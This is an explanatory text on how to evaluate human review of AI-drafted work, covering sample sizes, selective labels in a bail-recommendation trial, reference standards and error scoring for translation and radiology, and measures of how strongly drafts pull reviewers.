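For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent cases. That is about 720 per arm to detect a fall from 10% to 6%, and about 2,300 to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Halving a rare error rate may matter a great deal to patients or clients, yet it takes a much larger study to see.

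Judgements by the same reviewer are not independent, because some reviewers are consistently better than others. If the evaluator randomises people and each handles m cases, the number of cases has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)r

where r measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 28 decisions per person. With r at 0.05, the multiplier is 2.35, and detecting the fall from 10% to 6% takes about 1,700 cases and 60 reviewers in each arm. The median trial had 89 people altogether.

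Giving each reviewer ten times as many cases would only reduce the number of reviewers needed from 60 to about 38, so recruiting more people is usually the better use of money. Randomising cases instead of people largely avoids the need for extra reviewers. The median trial that randomised cases had about 28 people, compared with about 100 for trials that randomised people.

Small studies often report no significant difference in accuracy, which readers can easily mistake for proof that the draft did no harm. Acosta and colleagues found no significant difference in errors, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and between scans. But their averages correspond to about 8 clinically significant errors in 30 reports with drafts and 11 in 29 without. Even if every error were independent, those counts would be compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors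 with drafts to 75% more.

### When the decision hides the outcome

In a reading study, the evaluator can check every answer against a reference standard, but in live work the decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. This is called the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of a company that made small loans and had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved. When an AI would have lent to someone the officers turned down, nobody could tell whether that person would have repaid.

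Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomising access to the AI can partly overcome the problem that some errors are unobservable. Their example is a judge who either releases an arrestee without payment or requires cash bail. They count a release as wrong if a new crime follows, and bail as wrong if the person would have committed no crime if released without it. The court can observe the first kind of error but not the second.

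Suppose a court randomly assigns 2,000 cases, so that the judge sees an AI recommendation in half of them:

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 580 |
| Cash bail, so behaviour after release without bail is unknown | 250 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Wrongful releases fell by 10. Random assignment makes the number of harmless people the same in both arms, apart from chance. If each arm has H harmless people, needless bail is H − 600 without the recommendation and H − 580 with it, an increase of 20 whatever the value of H. The recommendation therefore caused a net increase of 10 errors, or one percentage point.

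In general, the change in loss is

(change in wrongful releases) − ℓ × (change in harmless releases)

where ℓ is the cost of needless bail relative to a wrongful release. At ℓ = 1 the recommendation does harm in this example. Below ℓ = 0.5 it helps. The method gives only the difference between the arms, and each arm's own error rate remains unknown.

Apart from randomisation, this relies on two assumptions. The first is that the recommendation affects what arrestees do only through the judge's decision, which might not hold if the judge told them about the recommendation. The second is that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect decisions in later cases, which is the carry-over problem again. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest to make the second assumption more plausible. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier test of the same trial found no sign of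 carry-over, but may have been too weak to detect it.

The AI alone is harder to assess because no arm of the study let it decide. When it agrees with the judge, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. When the judge released someone and the AI would have set bail, the outcome shows which was right. But when the judge set bail and the AI would have released the person, nobody knows what the person would have done if released. The evaluator can only calculate the AI's best and worst possible results, by assuming that none of these people would have committed crimes or that all of them would have.

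### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment scores an arrestee's risk from age and criminal history, and the scores lead to a recommendation for or against cash bail. Their data covered 1,891 first-arrest cases.

Judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 24.5% when they had. Seeing it therefore influenced their decisions, but it did not significantly change their overall error rate, wrongful releases or needless bail.

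The paper's preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the 30.1% of cases in which the judge and the tool disagreed. In 20.7% of cases, the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 9.4%, the judge set bail against the tool's advice, so we don't know what would have happened if the person had been released. If we use this arm alone and count both types of error equally, we can only place the difference in error rate between tool and judge within a range 18.8 percentage points wide (twice 9.4). Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both arms.

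Even a wide range can be enough to answer some questions. The tool alone would have imposed significantly more needless bail than the judges did. Among non-white arrestees, its overall error rate for new crime was also significantly higher than the judges'. The preprint also reports higher overall error rates for the tool on missed court dates and new violent crime. Judges were clearly preferable if needless bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. At lower values, the data did not show which was better.

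Ben-Michael and colleagues call these results an illustration because they had data on only about 40% of the enrolled cases. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarize the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* and report similar results. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations, but the share of arrestees who committed new crimes did not differ significantly (28% when the tool was available and 27% when it was not). They think the most likely reasons are that the tool predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people.

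One limit of the method is that it counts bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime without it, even if bail would not prevent the crime. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also considers what would happen under bail, using 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah. Whether the tool helped depended on how heavily the researchers penalized bail, crime and unnecessary detention. This fuller analysis requires a stronger assumption that the researchers know everything relevant the judge knew. The assumption is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from written files that the researchers obtained.

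### A checklist for reading a study

- What did people without the draft work from, and could they have used AI anyway?
- Did chance decide who had the draft, and did the same people work both with and without it?
- Did anyone see a case twice? If the AI reading always came second, part of the gain may come from the second look.
- Did reviewers start from the draft, as they would at work, and have a realistic amount of time?
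- How often were the drafts wrong, and did the researchers plant the errors?
- How many reviewers took part, how many errors did each arm contain, and did the analysis allow for differences between reviewers?
- Did the decisions hide any outcomes, and how did the researchers deal with the missing ones?

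## Deciding what counts as a correct result

All the scores described so far depend on a reference standard. For a yes-or-no question, the standard is one answer per case. A radiology report or a translation has many acceptable versions, so an evaluator can't mark a text wrong just because it differs from the reference answer. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and that person's judgement can be wrong, inconsistent or influenced by the draft.

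### Building the standard

The easiest reference standard to obtain is a document that a professional wrote during routine work, but such documents contain errors. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to assess reports on 600 chest X-ray studies. Three of them read each report without knowing whether a radiologist or an AI model, MAIRA-X, had written it. They wanted changes in 15.5% of the radiologists' original reports and found a critical error in 3.0%. An evaluator who used those originals as the answer key would penalise a draft for avoiding their errors.

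A stronger standard combines the judgements of several experts who work separately. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) used a majority vote among five radiologists, drawn from a pool of 18, to decide which conditions were visible on a set of X-rays. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Voting helps less when experts tend to make the same mistakes. For one of their measures, Tanno and colleagues used the share of votes instead of the majority decision, which distinguishes a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote.

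Voting works less well for finding errors in a text, because an expert has to notice an error before voting on it. If three experts each independently have a 40% chance of noticing a subtle error, at least one will notice it 78% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 35% of the time. In the MAIRA-X study, the radiologists flagged 671 faulty or missing sentences, and 82% of these were flagged by only one of the three readers. A majority vote would discard all of that 82%, though some were presumably real errors that the other two readers missed and others were matters of taste.

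In adjudication, evaluators collect everything that any expert flagged, and a senior panel rules on each item. When Sharma and colleagues did this for critical errors, the share of reports judged free of them rose from 97.0% to 98.8% for radiologists and from 95.3% to 96.9% for the AI. The panel reviewed only reports that someone had already flagged as critical, so it could remove errors from the count but not add any.

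Outcomes such as a biopsy result or an appeal court's ruling can settle questions that experts disagree on, but they arrive late. The selective labels problem also applies, since doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that nobody found suspicious.

The choice of experts can change the result as much as the way their views are combined. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators reassess Chinese-to-English translations from a research competition. The competition's crowd workers had compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese source, and had ranked one human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked the same translation second of ten, behind another human translation.

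### How drafts contaminate the standard

Experts who have seen the draft can no longer provide an independent standard for judging it. The first section's example of 1,000 cases shows how much this can matter. The drafts were wrong in 100 cases and the joint results in 58. The reviewer could have produced that result by correcting 60 wrong drafts and making 18 right ones wrong.

| Answer key | Errors counted in drafts | Errors counted after review |
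|---|---|---|
| Independent and correct | 100 | 58 |
| From experts who saw the drafts and accepted half of the wrong ones | 50 | 68 |
| The reviewed texts themselves | 78 | 0 |

In the middle row, the answer key repeats the draft's mistake in 50 cases. If the reviewer corrected 30 of those, the key counts all 30 corrections as errors, along with 20 wrong drafts the reviewer missed elsewhere and 18 correct drafts the reviewer made wrong. Review reduced errors by 42 but appears to have increased them by 18. The bottom row overstates the benefit of review because it uses the edited drafts as the answer key, which counts every change as an improvement and leaves out every error the reviewer missed.

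Organisations can easily end up in the bottom row, because the approved documents are already in their files. In a supplementary analysis, Sharma and colleagues similarly measured how closely each report matched the version their radiologists had corrected. The radiologists had left most reports unchanged, so most were compared with an identical copy, and high scores were almost guaranteed. The study's main results don't depend on this comparison.

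Experiments on AI-assisted labelling show how strongly suggestions can shift a reference standard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about vaccination and the pandemic, and a label counted as correct if at least three chose it. Only some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

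The annotators' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked without its suggestions, and by 81% to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of majority labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unassisted set and 0.79 against the assisted one.

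The suggestions also changed the conclusions that could be drawn from the data. Unassisted workers identified "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in 4 excerpts, while workers who saw suggestions identified it in 19. Majority voting did not prevent this, because all five voters had seen the same suggestions. High agreement among experts is therefore weak evidence of a good standard if they all saw the same draft.

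That study used crowd workers on a subjective task, but *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found a similar shift among expert annotators. Their agreement with an AI model's labels averaged 43.9% without its suggestions and 71.5% with them. Neither study shows that the assisted labels were worse, since some suggestions may have corrected human mistakes. But even if they were better, labels that depend on the model's output can't independently test the model.

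The safest approach is to have the experts work only from the source material, and to score drafts and reviewed texts afterwards without knowing which is which. If AI help is unavoidable, experts can label a random subset without it to show how much the help changes their judgements. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave evaluators translations in which an AI had marked suspected errors. To catch evaluators who simply accepted the marks, they included some translations with deliberately added errors that the AI had not marked.

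An older answer key also needs checking. Freitag and colleagues suspected that their human reference translations from Chinese were edited machine output, because the errors were distributed much like those in machine translations, but they found that the translators had worked without machine drafts.

### Scoring errors by type and severity

Once experts have found the errors, the evaluator has to turn them into a number. Translation has the most developed system for this, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out its current form. An evaluator marks each error and records its type, such as a mistranslation or an omission, and its severity. The default penalties are 0 for a neutral remark, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error that seriously affects the meaning or use of the text,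 and 25 for a critical error that makes the text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. An organisation can also give some types more weight than others. The basic score is

quality = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words)

Suppose a correct translation of a medicine leaflet contains this 20-word sentence:

*Take one tablet twice daily with food, do not drink alcohol during treatment and store tablets in a dry place.*

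The AI's draft leaves out "with food" and has "dried place" instead of "dry place". An evaluator might call the omission major and the wrong word minor, for a total penalty of 6. If the source sentence also has 20 words, the score is 100 × (1 − 6/20) = 70. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, the pass mark is 99, which allows 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, so the sentence fails badly. But if the sentence is part of a 1,000-word leaflet with no other errors, the leaflet scores 99.4 and passes. If the draft had also left out "not", that critical error would raise the total penalty to 31 and lower the leaflet's score to 96.9. Many organisations fail any text with a critical error, whatever its score.

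The example also shows why scores for short texts are unreliable. Lommel and colleagues advise against scoring samples of less than about 250 words this way, and cite earlier work suggesting that a stable score takes more than 200 sentences. Long texts have a different problem, because the number of errors a buyer will accept may not rise in proportion to length. One large buyer of translations would fail a single page for one major mistranslation and seven pages for three or four, rather than the seven that a constant rate would imply.

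Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a quicker alternative. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), evaluators mark errors as minor or major without classifying their type, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. In the paper's examples, a translation that lost only a speaker's label scored 86, and one that turned chard into lard and collards into cabbages scored 17. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) added descriptions to the scale. A translation that conveys the main ideas but has noticeable inaccuracies or omissions belongs between 45 and 60, so an evaluator might give the leaflet sentence 55.

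ESA took about a third less time per passage than MQM and ranked translation systems about equally well. The ESA evaluators' overall scores produced better rankings than penalties calculated from the errors they marked. However, ESA doesn't show which types of error to fix, and its evaluators can miss obvious problems. When Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, ESA evaluators marked the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM evaluators. The ESA evaluators did give the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases.

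The penalties are value judgements, like the loss for a missed cancer in the first section. Freitag and colleagues used 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one. A text with four minor errors scores better than a text with one major error under MQM's default penalties (4 against 5), but worse under the Parliament's (200 against 150). An evaluator should fix the penalties before seeing the results.

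### Scoring radiology reports

Radiology's best-known scale comes from RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer review programme. A second radiologist scores an earlier report 1 if they agree with it, 2 if they find an understandable miss, or 3 if they find a discrepancy that a radiologist should catch most of the time. The reviewer adds the letter a if a discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant, or b if it is likely to be.

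RADPEER's numbers indicate how excusable a miss was, which matters for assessing a colleague, but the letter matters more for the patient. RADPEER gives one grade to the whole report, and the second radiologist's judgement is not independent because they can usually see the earlier report.

Comparing reports finding by finding gives more detail. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split a reference report and a draft into single findings, match those about the same thing, and grade the differences. Each finding is critical, urgent, notable or routine, and the main score is the number of errors above routine.

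In the RadMatch illustration, doctors ordered a scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs. The reference report rules out a clot and describes fluid in the lung tissue. The draft has three significant errors: it doesn't mention a clot (an omission), says there is no fluid in the lung tissue (a contradiction) and reports a pneumonia that isn't in the reference report (an unsupported finding). It also understates the fluid around one lung, but RadMatch counts that as a partial match, not an error.

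When three radiologists checked RadMatch's output on 60 pairs of reports, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They agreed with its grading less often, upholding the "significant" rating for only 75 of 100 errors. RadMatch relies entirely on the reference report, so if the draft mentions a real fracture that the reference report's author overlooked, RadMatch counts the fracture as an error.

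### Why edit distance measures effort

Many organisations already record how much reviewers change, and it is tempting to use that as a quality score. The usual measure in translation is the human-targeted translation edit rate:

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected text

HTER is based on the smallest number of edits needed to turn the draft into the reviewer's version. An edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one word, or moving a group of words.

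Suppose the AI had translated the leaflet sentence correctly and a reviewer accidentally deleted the "not". That is one edit in a sentence of about 20 words, so HTER is 0.05, but patients now read an instruction to drink alcohol. Another reviewer changes the correct translation to "Swallow one pill twice daily with meals, do not consume alcohol during therapy and keep pills in a dry location." These eight replacements give an HTER of 0.40 but leave the instructions essentially the same.

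HTER counts corrections and new mistakes alike because it has no independent standard of correctness. A low value may mean that the draft was good or that the reviewer barely read it. HTER also measures effort incompletely, since a draft that a reviewer checks for ten minutes and leaves unchanged scores 0. It is useful for estimating how much rewriting a system's drafts need, and the recorded edits are a starting point for tracing errors to their source.

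### How far experts disagree

Even experts often disagree about the same text. In the MAIRA-X study, each radiologist rated reports as having a critical error, having only insignificant errors, or being acceptable. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.44, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. In one case, a radiologist reported a critical error in the position of a catheter, another only wanted to add that the image had cut off part of the chest, and the third would have changed nothing.

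Reviewers find it harder to agree on an error's severity than on its existence. Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors into CT reports, all intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists who didn't know which errors had been inserted rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two radiologists' agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors but 0.40 for the number of significant ones. RadMatch's agreement with radiologists on significant errors was 0.45, about as high as their agreement with each other, though that is a low standard.

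Translators differ just as much. Kocmi and colleagues compared two teams that had applied MQM to the same translations, and one found 0.53 errors per passage while the other found 3.37. When annotators repeated the work after two months, their new marks overlapped with their earlier ones in only 29% of cases.

AI judges also give different answers about what counts as correct. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, asked seven models whether each of 4,031 corrected translations still needed editing. The share flagged ranged from 5% to 32%, depending on the model. An evaluator who changes the judging model partway through a study could easily mistake the resulting change in the share flagged for an improvement in the drafts.

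### What disagreement does to a small gain

With right-or-wrong scoring, mistakes in the reference standard make a real gain look smaller. Suppose the standard catches a share s of the wrong results and wrongly condemns a share f of the right ones. If the true error rate is p, the measured rate is

f + (s − f) × p

Subtracting one measured rate from another cancels the first f, so the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (s − f). If review lowers the error rate from 10% to 6%, and the standard has s = 0.80 and f = 0.05, the measured rates are 12.5% and 9.5%, and the measured gain is 3 points instead of 4. By the formula in the previous section, detecting it would take about 1,700 independent cases per arm instead of about 720.

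The MAIRA-X results fit this pattern. Adjudication lowered the rate of critical errors from 3.0% to 1.2% for radiologists and from 4.7% to 3.1% for the AI. The gap barely changed, from 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points, as expected if the panel mainly removed false alarms that were about equally common in both. But the AI's rate rose from about 1.6 to 2.6 times the radiologists' rate. A ratio of error rates is therefore especially sensitive to how strict the standard is.

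All this assumes that the standard has the same s and f in both arms. If the experts who built it had seen the drafts, s and f differ between drafts and reviewed texts. This can make a real gain look like a loss, as in the table above, and a larger sample won't correct it.

Random disagreement on a continuous scale can hide an average gain, though it doesn't shrink it. In Zouhar and colleagues' main experiment, two professional translators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average. Agreement was closest when three translations were on the screen, and in that setting the two best systems were only 0.6 points apart. If the disagreement is roughly bell-shaped, an average difference of 17 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 for a single rating. Detecting a gain of 2 points would then take about 900 texts per arm, even if all texts were equally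 difficult.

Some raters are consistently stricter than others, which accounts for part of the disagreement. Among Freitag and colleagues' six raters for Chinese, the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50, while the three best machine systems were within 0.16 of one another. If strict raters scored more of the reviewed texts, their strictness could easily hide a real improvement. This difference largely cancels out when the same person scores both the draft and the reviewed version of each text, in random order and without being told which is which.

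## Measuring how far a draft pulls the reviewer

A reviewer can approve a wrong draft and still have used good judgment. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right, the drafts are right 95% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. In 1,000 cases they disagree 230 times, and the draft is right in 190 of those. If the reviewer has nothing to indicate which drafts are wrong, they do best by following the draft every time. That lets through 40 errors the reviewer would have avoided alone, but prevents 190 they would have made.

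Anchoring is the part of a draft's influence that its information doesn't justify. For example, a doctor who always checks a patient's allergies before recommending an antibiotic might skip the check when a drafted reply already recommends one. The doctor has the information needed to catch a mistake and would have used it without the draft.

Sensible deference and anchoring both make reviewers agree with drafts, so a high agreement rate can't distinguish them. Both also lead to the right result when the draft is right. An evaluator therefore has to check whether reviewers do worse on cases where the draft is wrong than they would have without a draft.

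Over-reliance means accepting a wrong draft in a case the reviewer would have got right alone, and under-reliance means rejecting a right draft in favour of a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues object that these labels don't distinguish cases where the better choice was obvious from cases where the options were nearly equal. The 40 errors in the example all count as over-reliance, even though the reviewer followed the best available policy. So a count of over-reliance measures harm but doesn't by itself show that reviewers were careless.

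### Why a draft might pull

One proposed cause is insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the answer in front of them, changes it until it seems acceptable, and stops too close to where they began.

In experiments on advice, people stay close to their own first answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 students estimate the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them another student's estimates and let them revise. On average, they moved only 27% of the way towards the other estimate. Yaniv attributes this to people knowing the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. A written draft could reverse that imbalance, because it often includes reasons, while a reviewer who hasn't yet worked through the case has none. The experiment doesn't test this, because the students always answered first and saw only numbers.

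Other evidence also suggests that people save effort. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when the right answer mattered to them, such as in an email to their boss, than when little depended on it, such as in judging the mood of a tweet. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more when an AI's output is harder to check.

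Fluent writing may hide faults too. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care clinics. The AI's draft replies often missed clinical context. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. But these findings don't separate the effect of good prose from that of having an explanation at all. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats fluency as a plausible cause that still needs a direct test. Such a test could put the same mistake into a polished draft and a clumsy one.

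Omissions may be harder for reviewers to catch than false statements, because nothing in the draft prompts a reviewer to think of, for example, a missing warning. Evaluators can test this by planting both kinds of error in drafts and reporting separately how often reviewers catch each kind.

### Measures that need a first answer

When people answer before they see the AI's advice, an evaluator can measure how far they move. For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) writes as

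weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice is 0 for a person who ignores the advice, 1 for a person who adopts it and 0.5 for a person who averages it with their own first estimate. In Yaniv's sample question, a student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser guesses 1830. If the student's final answer is 1885, the weight of advice is 20/75, or 0.27.

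The weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward the advice, but not whether the move makes their answer more accurate. The canal opened in 1869, so this student should have moved further, but adopting the advice completely would have produced a worse answer than 1885. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the first answer is needed because a person whose final answer is close to the model's may have moved there because of the model or may have started there.

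The ratio is erratic when the advice is close to the first answer. Someone who first says 100, receives advice of 101 and finally says 104 has a weight of 4. To limit this, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excluded cases where the advice was less than five units from the first answer, and cut the remaining ratios off at 0 and 1. The average weights were then 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Yaniv also found that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own answer. Two AI systems can therefore get different average weights just because one gives advice that is further from people's first answers.

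For categorical answers, researchers often use the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, prefer it to the agreement percentage, which also counts cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. In the example that opened this section, a reviewer who ignored every draft would still agree with 77% of them.

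The switch fraction doesn't show whether people were right to switch. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore split the disagreements according to who was right:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

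Suppose a reviewer and a draft disagree in 70 yes-or-no cases:

| First answer | Draft | Cases | Reviewer switches | Reviewer holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 12 | 18 |

Relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 18/30, or 0.60. The reviewer corrected 28 wrong answers and changed 12 right ones to wrong, for a net gain of 16 cases.

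Part of that gain needed no judgement. The draft was right in 40 of the 70 disagreements, so a reviewer who switched every time would have gained 10 cases (40 minus 30). This reviewer switched 40 times, and switching that often at random would have gained about 6 cases. The other 10 cases in this reviewer's gain came from recognising which drafts to follow.

A quick way to check whether reviewers can tell right drafts from wrong ones is to compare how often they switch to each. Here the rates are 70% for right drafts and 40% for wrong ones, a gap of 30 points. A reviewer who can't tell them apart has a gap of about zero, however often they switch.

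Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. People who saw the AI's answer without an explanation mostly kept their own answers, whether the AI was right or not. They switched to 30% of right advice (a relative AI reliance of 0.30) and 28% of wrong advice (a relative self-reliance of 0.72). Schemmer and colleagues took the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this group rejected right advice almost as often. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

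Both ratios leave out cases where the draft matches the first answer, but a matching draft can also do harm. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who answered in teams, then saw suggestions from two AI systems and answered again. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right suggestion (under-reliance), and gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion 1.7% of the time. But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AI systems agreed with the team's wrong answer.

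The ratios also leave out new answers. When neither the team nor the AI had been right, the team still found the right answer in 5.5% of cases. These cases probably matter more in document review, where an editor can combine parts of a draft with their own knowledge.

### When the reviewer starts from the draft

None of these measures works when the reviewer starts by editing a finished draft, because there is no first answer to compare with the final one. Suppose a reviewer lets through 40 of 100 wrong drafts. Many researchers would report 40% over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies judged reliance this way, from the advice and the final decision. But if the reviewer would have got 30 of those 40 cases wrong without the drafts, the drafts caused only 10 errors.

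Asking reviewers for an answer before they see the draft would fill the gap, but Yaniv et al. (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion give too little weight to other people's views. A study that does this may therefore understate how far drafts pull reviewers in an office where they see the draft first.

The amount of editing isn't a good measure of how far a draft pulls the reviewer, because light editing can also mean that the draft was good. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, which could be because the AI drafts pulled them more or because those drafts needed less editing.

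A better method is to give the same case to randomly chosen groups of reviewers, some with a wrong draft and some with no draft:

pull of a wrong draft = error rate with the wrong draft − error rate with no draft

Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, and the medical record shows that the patient takes a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen dangerous. An evaluator randomly divides 300 doctors into three equal groups, with these made-up results:

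| What the doctor starts from | Unsafe replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No draft | 10 |
| A draft that says ibuprofen is safe | 55 |
| A draft that warns against ibuprofen | 4 |

The pull of the wrong draft is 45 percentage points, which is 55 minus the percentage of doctors who would have missed the danger without any draft. The right draft prevents 6 unsafe replies per 100.

If one draft in 20 is wrong, doctors with drafts send an average of 6.6 unsafe replies per 100, compared with 10 without drafts. Drafts reduce unsafe replies as long as fewer than about 12% of the drafts are wrong. Drafts can therefore help overall even when they pull doctors strongly. Reducing the pull is still worthwhile, because the record contained everything the doctors needed to catch the mistake.

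The same comparison works for omissions if the evaluator counts the replies that lack the warning. It needs a range of cases, since one error may be unusually easy or hard to spot. It measures the effect on a group, so it can't identify which doctors would have answered correctly without the draft.

Some published results already have this form. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, described in the first section, the pull was about 16 points on questions the model got wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without AI. Sánchez notes that accuracy fell sharply among mammogram readers who received wrong suggestions.

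Many decisions have no agreed right answer. For these, an evaluator can write two acceptable drafts that reach different conclusions and give each reviewer one at random. Suppose one draft advises a patient to start a medicine now and the other advises waiting a month. If 70% of the doctors with the first draft recommend starting now, compared with 40% of those with the second, the choice of draft changed the decision for at least 30% of doctors. This method needs no reference standard, but it can't show which decision was better.

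Both groups should get the same information about who wrote the draft. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites a finding that experts edit a draft differently if they believe an AI wrote it. An organisation could run this test in live work if it would be willing to use either draft, but drafts with dangerous mistakes should be tested in a simulation.

### Which remedies reduce the pull

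A remedy should make reviewers less likely to accept wrong drafts without making them reject right ones. Researchers therefore have to test it on both, because a fall in the overall acceptance rate could just mean that reviewers have become more suspicious of all drafts.

Requiring reviewers to answer first may protect them from wrong drafts, but it can also lead them to reject correct ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered, saw the AI's answer and could then revise. Their accuracy rose to only 49.8%, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that answering first made people rely too little on the AI, because every participant answered first. For long documents, answering first also uses up much of the time that a draft saves. It would be faster to have reviewers write down just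 their main conclusions before they open the draft.

Explanations of the AI's answer have a mixed record. Schemmer and colleagues showed half of their participants which words in a hotel review had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.39, which was borderline statistically significant. Relative self-reliance fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.69, which could be chance. The gap between how often people switched to right advice and how often they switched to wrong advice grew from about 1 percentage point to 8, so the explanations may have helped people a little to tell right advice from wrong.

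Other explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw only the features behind the AI's answer. But the people who saw examples also abandoned their own correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation.

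*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

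Displaying the AI's confidence has a different weakness. Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, as they should, but their final answers were no more accurate. The cases where the AI was unsure were also hard for people, so they had no better answer to give.

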